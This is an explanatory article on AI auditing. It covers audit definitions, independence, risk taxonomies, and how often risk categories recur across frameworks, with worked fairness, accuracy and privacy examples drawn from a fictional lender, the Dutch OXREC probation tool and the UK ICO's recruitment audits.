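# Recurring Risk Categories in AI Audits: Transparency, the Black-Box Problem and How Auditors Know What to Expect

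## What an AI audit is and how auditors use the word risk

An AI audit is a systematic evaluation of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated claims, expectations or standards. Regulators, consultancies, journalists, academics and civil society groups audit systems that screen job applicants, score borrowers, rank search results or answer questions. Audits are meant to support accountability by giving people outside the engineering team information they can use to challenge a system or demand changes to it. Most audits examine the same few categories of risk: performance, fairness, privacy, security, governance and transparency.

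AI auditing takes its name and much of its vocabulary from financial auditing. The practice of testing from outside comes more from social science, where researchers in the 1960s began to check whether employers and lenders obeyed new US civil rights laws. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist who traces this history in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), counts an airline dispute among the earliest AI audits. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept dropping out of the search results in SABRE, a booking system American Airlines had developed in 1960, and they compiled the evidence. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display bias". In 2023, New York City introduced Local Law 144, which requires companies that use AI tools in hiring to publish audit reports.

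### What counts as an audit

The word "audit" has no settled meaning. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that lawmakers who write "audit" into a statute may mean either a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a definition from the Marquand House Collective, which includes Metaxa and wrote the 2026 book *Auditing AI*. It defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to an AI system. This definition is broad enough to include an evaluation by the team that built the system.

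Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit more narrowly in *AI auditing*. They require an independent assessor, a named target, explicit expectations, and the aim of holding somebody to account. By independence they mean operational separation from the engineers, so a unit inside the same company can qualify if it is separate enough. They applied the other conditions strictly when they collected academic audits from 2018 to 2022, keeping 341 papers and excluding studies of hypothetical models that the researchers had trained themselves, as well as papers on fairness in the abstract.

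The two definitions differ on whether a product team that tests its own work is doing an audit. Diakopoulos would rather call that "evaluation" or "assurance", and there are practical reasons for this caution. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies with the most capable models, describes safety teams under pressure to narrow their checks or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. It also cites research on cohesive teams whose members stop voicing doubts. A self-assessment may draw on far better access than any outsider gets, but outsiders have little reason to believe it.

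*AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, a Compact article that sets out an audit approach from the accounting firm KPMG, describes a fictional lender, SmartLoan, that helps illustrate the remaining distinctions. SmartLoan's software uses an applicant's income, regular expenses, payment behaviour and debts to predict how likely they are to repay, then turns the prediction into a risk score. It compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to approve the application, reject it or pass it to staff for manual review. It also tells applicants what would have changed the result, such as an extra €500 of monthly income. The EU's AI Act classes this kind of credit scoring as high-risk.

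SmartLoan's engineers might run their model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases that yields a score. An auditor can use the score as evidence, but somebody still has to decide whether it is good enough and whether the product behaves in use as the model did in the test. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the AI auditing company Eticas, gives an example based on published benchmark results. These results show how an early GPT-4 model handled email addresses that a user had placed in its context. The model disclosed none of them at first, 51% after the prompt included one example of such a disclosure, and 84% after three examples. To turn these rates into a finding, the Eticas team needed thresholds for how serious each rate is and a rule that the worst result sets the grade. The model received an E on a scale from A to E. An average would have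 hidden how sharply disclosure rose after only a few examples. The team still calls the exercise a proxy for a live audit, since a deployed system can behave differently under real queries than a model does on a benchmark.

An outside body issues a certificate after an audit, and the certificate's value depends on what the audit covered. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, covers how a company organises its AI work. SmartLoan could therefore be certified under it even if its model kept rejecting creditworthy borrowers. Compact notes that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 42006, the companion standard for certification bodies, covers the assurance of individual AI systems.

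### Who audits, and what they examine

Auditors can be internal or external to an organisation, but writers disagree about where the boundary lies. In ISO's general standard, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), an internal or first-party audit is one that an organisation conducts on itself or has someone conduct on its behalf. External audits are either second-party, conducted by customers or other interested parties, or third-party, conducted by independent bodies such as certifiers and regulators. Birhane and colleagues instead define internal auditors as those who have a contractual relationship with the target, and external auditors as those who have none.

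If SmartLoan pays a certification firm to examine it, ISO would call that firm an external auditor, while Birhane and colleagues would call it internal. They also classify the "independent auditors" in the EU's Digital Services Act as internal. ISO's usage is more common, so readers can't tell from the word "external" alone who paid for an audit.

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, observe that internal auditors see more of the company's processes but run a greater risk of collusion, and that managers may ignore advice that threatens the business. Auditors with no contract choose their own questions but often struggle to get information. They can still learn a good deal without the companies' help. Metaxa's group, for example, asked chatbots thousands of questions about abortion law and compared the answers with the law in each US state. Accuracy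 averaged about 78%, but ranged from 44% in North Dakota, where restrictions are heavy, to 99% in Vermont, where they are few.

That result is in tension with Mökander and colleagues' claim that audits of large language models need active collaboration from the developer to be feasible and effective. The claim is sound for an audit meant to give assurance about how a company builds its models, since an outsider cannot inspect internal procedures without permission. It is too strong for an audit meant to expose harm, as the SABRE case suggests. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) says both kinds of work are useful, because checks by a reasonably disinterested party push organisations to meet expectations, while inquiry without limits on its scope reveals risks and creates outside pressure to deal with them.

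Auditors also differ in what they examine. Mökander and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit for language models, which also fit the lender well enough. A governance audit covers the organisation, including who at SmartLoan is responsible for the model, how managers approve changes and what records they keep. A model audit covers only the repayment predictor, including its accuracy and its behaviour on unusual inputs. An application audit covers the whole product as applicants use it, including the threshold, the manual review and the explanations.

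An audit at one level can miss a problem that is obvious at another. The predictor might be equally accurate for every group while the staff who handle borderline cases treat some applicants more harshly, and a model audit would miss that. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole system or company from one component.

### From scope to report

A few terms recur at every stage of an audit. A criterion is a requirement the auditor judges the system against. A control is a measure the organisation has put in place to limit a risk, such as a written fairness policy or a rule that staff review borderline applications. ISO defines evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The auditor compares the evidence with a criterion to reach a finding of conformity or nonconformity.

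The audit of SmartLoan begins with its scope, which covers the parts of the company and system the auditor will examine, the period, and the criteria. Compact selects fairness, reliability and security. These are still only headings, and the auditor cannot compare evidence with "fairness" before picking a measure and a limit. That choice can decide the outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that SmartLoan approves 60% of men and 45% of women. Under the four-fifths rule, a US hiring test that Birhane and colleagues cite as an example of a precise standard, the lower rate must be at least 80% of the higher. Here it is 45/60, or 75%, so the system fails. If the auditor had instead used the statistical parity difference, which is one approval rate minus the other, with a limit of 20 percentage points, the system would have passed with a difference of 15 points.

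In the risk analysis that follows, the auditor works out where SmartLoan is most likely to fall short of the chosen criteria and plans the testing around those places. Compact acknowledges that some risks may drop out of the final scope because the goal is to assess compliance with the selected criteria. Birhane and colleagues describe the opposite sequence, in which auditors first discover what harms to look for, sometimes from the people affected, and then settle the standards. Mökander and colleagues distinguish a compliance audit, which compares a system with predefined requirements, from a risk audit, which starts from open questions about how the system works and what could go wrong. Fixing the criteria early makes an audit easier to repeat, but a harm that matches no criterion may go unexamined.

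The auditor then writes a work programme, which lists the procedures for each criterion. Compact pairs an inspection of SmartLoan's controls and records with a more technical check.

| Criterion | Controls and records to inspect | Technical check |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Fairness policies, documented steps against bias | Compare approval rates across groups, such as gender or age |
| Reliability | Logs of error rates and of drift, the change in a model's behaviour over time | Re-run past applications and compare the scores |
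| Security | Access controls and encryption rules | Examine about 5 to 10 data-handling operations for correct encryption and masking |

Auditors carry out the programme through two kinds of testing. Control testing inspects the controls, and substantive testing checks the system's outputs directly. Auditors need both, because SmartLoan may have an excellent fairness policy and still approve loans unequally. If the re-run reproduces every old score, the auditor has learned that the system is consistent, but a consistently unfair system would pass the same check. The security sample is small. If one operation in ten were faulty, a random sample of ten would still contain no faulty ones about a third of the time (0.9 to the tenth power is 0.35). The small sample matters more where people handle the data case by case than where software applies the same encryption to every record.

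Brundage and colleagues would give the company a structured chance to correct factual errors before the findings become final, but no say over the conclusions. The auditor then weighs all the findings together, and the report states the scope, the criteria, the period and any limits on access. Compact recommends that the report distinguish procedures that support "reasonable" assurance, such as substantive testing, from document and control reviews, which support only "limited" assurance. It also advises against any statement that implies certainty about future behaviour, which is sensible because SmartLoan could retrain its model the week after the auditor leaves. Readers of the report decide what happens next. Diakopoulos stresses that audits supply information but do not by themselves guarantee accountability.

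### Risk, mechanism and cause

"Risk" has several senses in auditing. ISO defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", a deviation from the expected that may be good or bad, and notes that people often express it by combining an event's likelihood with its consequences. Financial auditors also speak of audit risk, the chance that their own conclusion is wrong. In AI auditing, "risk" usually means a kind of harm that the system might do. An expected risk is one that the auditor has reason to believe is present before testing begins.

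Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that auditors should distinguish a risk from the mechanism through which it appears and from its cause. At SmartLoan, the risk is that people in one group get systematically worse outcomes than others. One mechanism would be poorer service, where the model predicts repayment less accurately for that group and so rejects people who would have repaid. The cause might be training data that includes very few people from that group.

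The same risk can arise in other ways. The Eticas taxonomy lists four mechanisms under it: compounded disadvantage for people who belong to several protected groups, design that excludes people with disabilities, worse performance for some groups, and uneven allocation of opportunities such as jobs or credit. Each needs its own test. Comparing error rates for men and women, for example, will not show that a blind applicant cannot complete an application form. The remedies also differ, since more representative data may improve an inaccurate model but will not make the form accessible.

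Many published lists of AI risks mix these levels. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give the example of catalogues that list "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" side by side. An auditor using such a list at SmartLoan could check for "discriminatory outcomes" by comparing approval rates. For "dataset bias", the auditor could count who appears in the training data, but a skewed count does not establish that any applicant lost a loan. For "lack of team diversity", the auditor would have no test to run on the system. An auditor who marked all three entries as failures might report three problems when applicants had suffered one. If the data looked balanced, the auditor might mark that entry as passed and stop, even though the threshold was still producing unequal approvals.

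The separation also affects how severe an auditor considers a given leak rate to be. When a user has entered personal data during a conversation, the Eticas team reserves its highest severity for disclosure rates of 60% or more. When the model has memorised the data in training, the highest band starts at 30%, because Eticas reasons that the user has some awareness of the exposure in the first case and none in the second. A single entry for "privacy leak" would not allow auditors to make that distinction. But the thresholds are one company's first attempt, and Eticas publishes its mechanisms and tests only for worked examples, so outsiders cannot yet check how well the scheme works across the taxonomy's 70 active subcategories.

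The boundary is not always clear, either. Galdon Clavell and colleagues list unrepresentative training data as a cause, then describe "dataset bias" as a mechanism in the next sentence. The slip is understandable, because the right label depends partly on what is being audited. Birhane and colleagues count examinations of training datasets as audits in their own right, and an auditor doing one would set out to measure skew in the data. An auditor of SmartLoan's decisions would treat that skew as a possible explanation to investigate after finding unequal approval rates or error rates.

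## Which risk categories recur across audit frameworks

SmartLoan's auditor can take the headings of a work programme from existing audit frameworks. Regulators, academics and accountancy bodies publish these frameworks, which set out what to examine in an AI system and often include the questions to ask. Most of them share a handful of headings. How often a heading appears depends on which documents one includes and whether one counts documents, questions or individual risks. Published counts differ most for privacy and transparency.

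### Three lists side by side

An expert group appointed by the European Commission published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in 2020. Companies can use this questionnaire to check their own systems against seven requirements. *Towards Algorithm Auditing* (Koshiyama et al., 2024) divides the technical assessment of an algorithm into four areas. Articles 9 to 15 of the EU's AI Act set legal requirements for high-risk systems such as SmartLoan.

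| Category | Assessment List | Koshiyama and colleagues | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Technical robustness and safety | Performance and robustness | Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Bias and discrimination | Checks for bias within data governance (Article 10) |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Algorithm privacy | No article of its own |
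| Security | Part of technical robustness and safety | No area of its own | Cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Governance | Human agency and oversight; accountability | No area of its own | Risk management (9), technical documentation (11), record-keeping (12), human oversight (14) |
| Transparency | Transparency | Interpretability and explainability | Information for deployers (Article 13) |
| Other | Societal and environmental well-being | None | None |

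Only performance and transparency have a heading in all three lists. Fairness lacks one only in the Act, which covers it in Article 10 by requiring the company that provides the system to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Privacy has no article in this part of the Act because the EU already has a data protection law. Governance is the subject of four of the seven articles but is not among Koshiyama and colleagues' four areas. The Act regulates companies, which need procedures and records, whereas the four areas describe properties of an algorithm. An auditor who relied only on the four areas could do a competent model audit of SmartLoan without asking who is responsible for the model.

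A shared heading can also cover different duties. Under transparency, the Assessment List includes traceability, explanations of decisions, and whether users know they are dealing with an AI system. Koshiyama and colleagues focus on explaining how an algorithm reaches its outputs. Article 13 sets out what a provider must tell the deployer, the business that uses the system. If SmartLoan's developer sold the software to a bank, it could satisfy Article 13 with a good manual for the bank's staff, even if rejected applicants learned nothing. The Act covers the applicant's right to an explanation separately, in Article 86.

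Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 9 to 15 were to apply to systems like SmartLoan from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so the original date may no longer hold.

### Thirty-three qualities in 58 documents

Three prominent lists are weak evidence of recurrence in general. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, read 58 documents on AI audits and counted the qualities each sets out to assess. They found 33 qualities, with an average of seven per document and 18 in the longest list.

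Technical performance, which includes accuracy and capability, appears in 69.0% of the documents. Transparency comes second at 56.9%, followed by accountability and robustness at 48.3% each. Safety (22.4%), security (20.7%) and privacy (19.0%) are much less common.

The sample is deliberately narrow. In November 2024 the team searched six databases for documents that mention auditing together with AI, and added 77 from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. They kept only English-language documents that examine how the parts of an AI system interact with one another, with their surroundings or with other systems. They excluded audits of a model by itself, as well as ISO and IEEE standards. Just over a third of the documents they kept deal with healthcare, and fewer than a third cover general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems.

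Nearly two-thirds of the documents propose an approach to auditing instead of applying an existing one, so the percentages mostly reflect what researchers think an audit should assess. They do not measure how often auditors in general test for each quality or how often they find a problem.

In a sample of 58, each document accounts for 1.7 percentage points, so the gap between accountability (28 documents) and lack of bias (26) means very little. The way the study divides the qualities matters more, because it lists lack of bias (44.8%, 26 documents), fairness (31.0%, 18) and non-discrimination (25.9%, 15) separately. If the 26 documents on bias include all the others, fairness in the broad sense ranks fifth. If the three groups barely overlap, it appears in every document and ranks first. The published percentages don't show how much the groups overlap.

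Transparency, by contrast, has a higher count because Davis and colleagues define it broadly, including traceability, visibility and provenance (the record of where something came from). They count explainability separately, at 19.0%, so about three times as many documents assess transparency as explainability. The 56.9% for transparency is therefore weak evidence of wide interest in explaining individual decisions.

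### Why counting questions changes the order

Counting the frameworks that mention transparency doesn't show how thoroughly each one covers it, since one may devote a single question to it and another thirty. For *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sewandono (2023) found 14 frameworks and coded their contents by topic. They include the EU's Assessment List, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, and a framework from the Institute of Internal Auditors.

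The academic frameworks typically focused on particular aspects of trustworthy AI, while those from auditing bodies and regulators tended to be the most extensive. Sewandono also compared the 14 frameworks with four common IT audit standards and frameworks, and concluded that AI audits need to cover a broader range of topics than IT audits. He attributes this to the number of different people and organisations that AI systems affect.

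Counting questions instead of documents gives long frameworks more weight. In Sewandono's appendix of each framework's coded contents, four of the 14 frameworks take up about two-thirds of the pages, and the EU's list alone takes up about a fifth. In a count of documents, each would make up one-fourteenth of the total. A count of questions therefore favours whatever a few thorough regulators and auditing bodies chose to spell out.

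Topics also differ in how easily they break into questions. An auditor checking SmartLoan's documentation might ask who approved the current model, on what date, after which tests, where the results are and who is allowed to change them. Explanations are closer to a single question, whether a rejected applicant can find out the reason, although it may take far longer to answer. In a hypothetical set of ten frameworks, nine ask one question each about explanations and three ask 20 each about documentation. Counting frameworks would put explanations ahead by nine to three, while counting questions would put documentation ahead by 60 to nine.

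System management and documentation should therefore rank higher by number of questions than by number of documents, and transparency and explainability should rank lower. Counting documents is more useful for seeing how widely authors agree that a topic belongs in an audit, while counting questions is a better guide to an auditor's workload, since somebody has to answer each one and supply evidence for it.

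### Risks in the MIT database

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest count. It collects published classifications of AI risk, most of them not written for auditors, and sorts the individual risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The database began with a systematic search in April 2024 and has grown since. Version 4, announced in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), added nine frameworks. The database now holds 74 documents and 1,725 risks.

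| Domain | Share of documents | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | 26% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | 19% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | 16% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 14% |
| Privacy and security | 67% | 13% |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | 7% |
| Misinformation | 47% | 5% |
| *Lack of transparency or interpretability (a subdomain of system safety)* | 30% | 3% |

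Broad headings recur more often partly because they cover more risks. A document counts towards the 78% for system safety if it mentions any of that domain's six subdomains, which range from unreliable performance to AI systems that pursue their own goals. No single subdomain in the database appears in more than 63% of documents. Transparency would look more prominent if Slattery and colleagues had made it a domain, with subdomains for documentation, disclosure and explanation.

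The seven domains rank in the same order by share of documents and by share of individual risks, but the subdomains do not. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of documents and exposure to toxic content in only 33%, yet toxic content accounts for more of the risks (8% against 6%). Lack of transparency and multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, each make up about 3% of the risks, but lack of transparency appears in 30% of documents and multi-agent risks in only five documents. A few authors who divide a new topic finely can list as many risks as a much larger group who each mention an older topic once or twice.

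The 30% for transparency is far below the 56.9% that Davis and colleagues report, but the two figures measure different things. Slattery and colleagues collect hazards and harms, and opacity seldom harms anyone directly. In their account, it mainly stops users from correcting errors and auditors from checking a system for bias and accuracy. Auditors therefore have a reason to care about opacity that may not apply to someone compiling a list of harms.

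The coding may also lower the figure, because Slattery and colleagues place each risk in only its most relevant subdomain. An entry about a biased hiring model that nobody can interpret might count only as discrimination. A single reviewer usually coded each risk, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way.

Privacy shows the opposite pattern. It appears in 19.0% of Davis and colleagues' documents, while 56% of the risk lists mention the leaking or inferring of sensitive information. Audit researchers may leave privacy to the separate assessments that data protection law already requires, but this is only a guess, and researchers who work on hospital systems would probably care about privacy more than most. Slattery and colleagues also point out that "privacy" can mean in one framework that a model does not leak its training data, and in another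 that citizens are free from government surveillance.

The median document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers all of them. An auditor who treats one respected framework as the full range of risks will probably miss categories that others include.

### Whether agreement is evidence of importance

Many of the teams behind these frameworks worked from the same material, so how often a heading such as fairness or transparency appears is not a reliable measure of its importance. Its frequency would be good evidence if dozens of teams had arrived at it independently.

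The EU expert group behind the Assessment List first set out the list's seven requirements in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and the preamble to the AI Act refers to the same seven as principles. Sewandono combined his 14 frameworks into a general one whose seven headings match those of the Assessment List almost word for word. The list, the Act and Sewandono's framework all include transparency, but they largely reflect the work of one expert group and should not be counted as three independent sources.

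Davis and colleagues acknowledge that many of their 58 documents refer to Western laws, the OECD's AI principles and the AI Act. Some of the documents also share authors; Metaxa, who traced the history of AI audits, co-wrote three of them.

Frameworks can share risk categories because they draw on a common source, as three documents in Slattery and colleagues' collection illustrate. All three are by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. The first, from 2021, is the most cited document in the collection, with more than 1,100 citations by November 2025. The second covers the same 13 subdomains as the first, and the third covers those 13 and two more. None of the three covers lack of transparency, so a team that took its headings from them would have left it out too.

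Slattery and colleagues also drew on Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 paper, adapting its six areas of risk to build the database's domains. Many entries did not fit, so the team added a seventh domain for system safety and put transparency there. Their search also favours related work, since 13 of the first 43 documents came from following citations to and from papers they had already included.

The known links between the risk lists are too few to overturn the results. Treating Weidinger and colleagues' three papers as one would change any percentage by less than three points. Borrowing headings from other teams' lists could have a much larger effect, but neither Davis and colleagues nor Slattery and colleagues trace it. The influence of law may be easier to study. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), researchers at MIT and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown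 University, have mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to taxonomies of risks and other topics. Comparing the dates of those documents with the dates of the risk lists might show which headings came from legislation.

Risk categories copied from earlier frameworks can still be useful. Teams are free to drop any category they find pointless, so one that remains in frameworks for radiology, hiring and policing is some evidence that teams in those fields found it useful. Auditors also have reason to examine a category if the law requires it, however it entered the framework. SmartLoan will have to meet Article 13 once it applies, whether or not poor documentation has ever led to a borrower being refused a loan. Recurrence is therefore a fairly good guide to what regulators and clients will ask about.

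The database is a much weaker guide to harm. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, and they say the field needs such assessments before anyone can set priorities. Neil Thompson, one of the team, says in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* that they hoped to notice if everyone focused on one type of risk "while overlooking others of similar importance". The database can show that a risk is rare in published lists, but deciding whether that risk deserves more attention takes other evidence.

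Records of actual incidents can add information about severity, which a count of frameworks lacks. The tracker described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate reported incidents for 13 kinds of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. But people submit the reports voluntarily, so the sample is biased, and the ratings leave out harms that build up across many small events, such as job losses. A lender that treats one group slightly worse in thousands of decisions may never produce an incident that anyone reports.

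In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that supposedly objective risks result from "human choices about what to name, measure, and address". In their view, technical framing favours technical fixes over questions of rights and remedy. The counts give this some support. Only 15.5% of Davis and colleagues' documents assess whether people who are harmed have any means of redress, less than a quarter of the share that assess technical performance. Frequency alone cannot show that redress deserves more attention, but its rarity in audits is also a weak reason to think it matters less.

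Davis and colleagues chose the documents in this sample because they showed an interest in how the parts of AI systems fit together, yet compatibility between those parts appears in only 10.3% of them. Clear authority over decisions, which they call oversight, appears in 6.9%. Both rank in the lower half by frequency. At SmartLoan, where staff review borderline cases, a failure in either could affect who gets a loan.

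## What auditors test, and find, under performance, fairness, privacy, security and governance

Performance, fairness, privacy, security and governance each have a workable definition, a usual test and borderline cases that competent auditors might classify differently.

### Performance

Performance covers accuracy and robustness. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines accuracy as how correct a system's outputs are for its intended task, on the measure the evaluator has chosen. A robust system keeps behaving acceptably when inputs or operating conditions change. The change may be natural, such as a new mix of applicants, or deliberate, such as an attacker manipulating the inputs.

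Auditors commonly use two measures of accuracy for systems that predict what people will do. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a system ranks people. For a system that predicts reoffending, it is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later reoffended got a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration compares the predicted probabilities with what happened. Among 100 people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should reoffend. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every score in a well-calibrated system would leave the AUC unchanged, but every predicted risk would be half what it should be.

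Both measures appear in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch justice inspectorate's February 2026 audit of OXREC. The Dutch probation service used this tool about 43,500 times a year to estimate whether a suspect or offender would reoffend within two years. Researchers at Oxford University had built it from data on Swedish prisoners. Its AUC was 0.75 in Sweden but 0.68 among Dutch probation clients, and the predicted risks were too high for the Dutch group. The developers therefore lowered everyone's score in the same way, which can correct calibration on average but cannot improve how the tool ranks people by risk.

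The inspectors then read the code and found faults that neither measure had revealed. Since 2018 the tool had swapped the formulas for detained and non-detained people, and it gave drug problems too little weight. To estimate the effect, the inspectors ran all possible combinations of inputs through the tool with and without the faults. For general reoffending, the faults put about 21% of cases in the wrong risk category (low, medium or high), usually one that was too low.

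The inspectors measured how often the system departed from its intended formula, which is itself often wrong about who will reoffend. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports this finding as a system that "gets it wrong 20% of the time", but the figure doesn't include the formula's own wrong predictions. The inspectors also simulated possible answers instead of sampling real clients, so the share of actual reports with the wrong category could be higher or lower.

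A robustness test needs an equally specific claim. For SmartLoan, the claim might be that no more than 8% of repayment predictions are wrong when a tenth of applicants leave out their regular expenses. The auditor could delete those entries from a tenth of past applications and re-run the model. A pass would not show how accurate the model would be in a recession. As Owotogbe and colleagues point out, evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness under another.

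Auditors also have to decide how well a tool must perform. *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), a report on audits by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a company that had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test and relied on it being "at least better than random". The ICO noted that this tool gave recruiters only indicative grades in limited areas, and that the same standard would usually be too low for a tool that made decisions by itself.

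The probation service's version of OXREC treated everyone as free of serious mental illness, so people with such an illness received scores that were too low. The inspectorate reported this under technical robustness, but an auditor comparing errors across groups could just as well report it under fairness. The category matters little as long as someone runs the test, but if separate teams handle robustness and fairness, each may assume that the other has done it.

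### Fairness

Owotogbe and colleagues define fairness as the extent to which a system avoids unjustified differences in outcomes between people or groups based on their characteristics. A test can measure a difference, but someone has to judge whether it is justified.

The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest. The ICO found that many recruitment companies set their minimum at 0.80, following the four-fifths rule. Suppose a hiring tool selects 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women:

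- Men: 200 / 500 = 40%
- Women: 120 / 400 = 30%
- Impact ratio: 30% / 40% = 0.75

The tool fails, though it would have passed if it had selected eight more women (128 of 400 is 32%, and 32/40 is 0.80).

The ratio does not reflect sample size. A tool that selected 20 of 50 men and 12 of 40 women would also score 0.75. If men and women were equally likely to be selected, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about a third of the time in the small sample, but only about two times in a thousand in the large one.

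The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool chose the right people. Suppose that 250 of the men and 150 of the women met the job's requirements, and that the tool selected only from among them. It then chose 80% of the qualified people in each group, but the ratio is still 0.75. Another tool could choose the best men and pick women at random, and its ratio would be 1.0 as long as it selected both groups at the same rate. Comparing selection rates among qualified candidates avoids this problem, but only if the measure of who is qualified is fair.

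The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The tool rejects 60% of men and 70% of women, a ratio of 0.86, but it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, a ratio of 0.75. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule can report a failure at 0.75. If the criterion is non-discrimination, 0.75 is only a reason to look further, because the ratio does not show what caused the gap.

Proxies, variables that stand in for a protected characteristic, make it hard to say what belongs in this category. The probation service removed migration background from OXREC but kept a neighbourhood score and income. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The responsible minister replied that the score selected on socio-economic status, not ethnicity.

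The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid largely sided with van Dijck. It relied on the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which classes both variables as likely proxies for race or nationality and allows them only under strict conditions. One condition is that they substantially improve the tool, and nobody had compared OXREC with and without them. To reassure critics, the probation service had argued that the neighbourhood score changes the predicted probability by only 0–2% on average, but such a small effect also weakens the case for keeping the score.

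Using a sensitive variable can be fair, however. The size of a Dutch state pension depends on how many years someone has lived or worked in the Netherlands, so a pension algorithm has to use that information. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether an algorithm is fair from its list of inputs alone.

### Privacy

Owotogbe and colleagues define privacy as the extent to which a system protects personal information from unauthorised access, disclosure, leakage or inference. Some auditors test this directly by trying to make a model reveal personal data, as Eticas does in its graded test. Data protection law also governs what data an organisation collects, what it uses them for and how long it keeps them.

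Auditors usually test the wider data protection duties by comparing the data an organisation holds with its stated purposes and retention periods. They also ask for a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which European and UK law require for high-risk uses of personal data. This document analyses the risks to people and sets out the measures to address them.

Having a DPIA proves little by itself. The probation service's DPIA covered its advisory work as a whole but did not mention the algorithms. In the UK, the ICO found a company that had left several DPIA questions unfinished or marked "N/A", and had not reviewed its DPIAs since 2019 despite significant changes to its tool. Retention policies can also mislead an auditor who reads only the policy. One recruitment database had a published limit of one year, but the company restarted that period whenever it updated a profile, so in practice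 it kept most profiles indefinitely.

Public information is a hard case for the narrower definition. Several recruitment companies had built databases by copying people's profiles from job networking sites and social media. The profiles were visible to anyone, and nobody broke into a system to get them. The ICO still objected because not all of these companies could show that the new use of the information was compatible with the purpose it was first collected for.

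### When a fairness test needs private data

To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor has to know which candidates are women. Employers often lack this information, and UK law is stricter about ethnicity, which it treats as a special category of data that needs additional justification.

Several companies in the ICO's audits tried to monitor bias by guessing gender and ethnicity, often from names. The ICO found this inadequate, partly because guessed ethnicity is still special category data, which the companies often created without a lawful basis or the candidates' knowledge. The guesses were also too inaccurate for this purpose, and worked only for broad groups such as "white", "black" and "Asian".

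The hiring example shows how much such errors can matter. Suppose the software mislabels 15% of the men as women and 15% of the women as men, whether or not they were selected.

| | Candidates | Selected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True men | 500 | 200 | 40.0% |
| True women | 400 | 120 | 30.0% |
| Labelled as men | 485 | 188 | 38.8% |
| Labelled as women | 415 | 132 | 31.8% |

The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.82, and the tool passes. Random mislabelling mixes the two groups, which brings their rates closer together. Errors that fall mostly on selected or rejected candidates could distort the ratio in either direction.

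For monitoring bias, the ICO prefers an optional survey after the recruitment process. This gives more accurate data, though people who decline to answer may have fared differently from those who respond. The ICO also considered the equality data that employers collect from new hires. Reusing those data would probably conflict with the rules limiting data to the purpose for which they were collected. The data also leave out everyone who was rejected, so they could not be used to calculate a selection rate.

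The restrictions make fairness testing harder, but they can also prevent misuse. One company that had guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity let recruiters filter people in or out by those guesses instead of using them to reduce bias.

Other risk categories also conflict. Collecting more personal data can make a tool more accurate but breach the duty to collect no more than necessary. Making a system more robust can reduce its accuracy, fairness or privacy, according to Owotogbe and colleagues. Removing migration background from OXREC avoided direct discrimination, but the developers gave every person 30.75% of the weight for a migration background. They chose that figure because it was the share of Swedish prisoners who had one. The inspectorate says they should have retrained the model, since removing one variable affects the proper weights of all the others.

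An auditor who treats each category separately could tell a company in one chapter to collect more data and in another to collect less. The ICO asks companies to record how they settled such trade-offs, and several could not show that they had considered them.

### Security

Security means protecting a system and its data against unauthorised access, alteration and loss. The usual tests come from ordinary IT auditing. Auditors compare who has access with who needs it, check that former employees no longer have access, and trace software changes through testing and approval. They may also try restoring a backup or hire specialists to try to break in.

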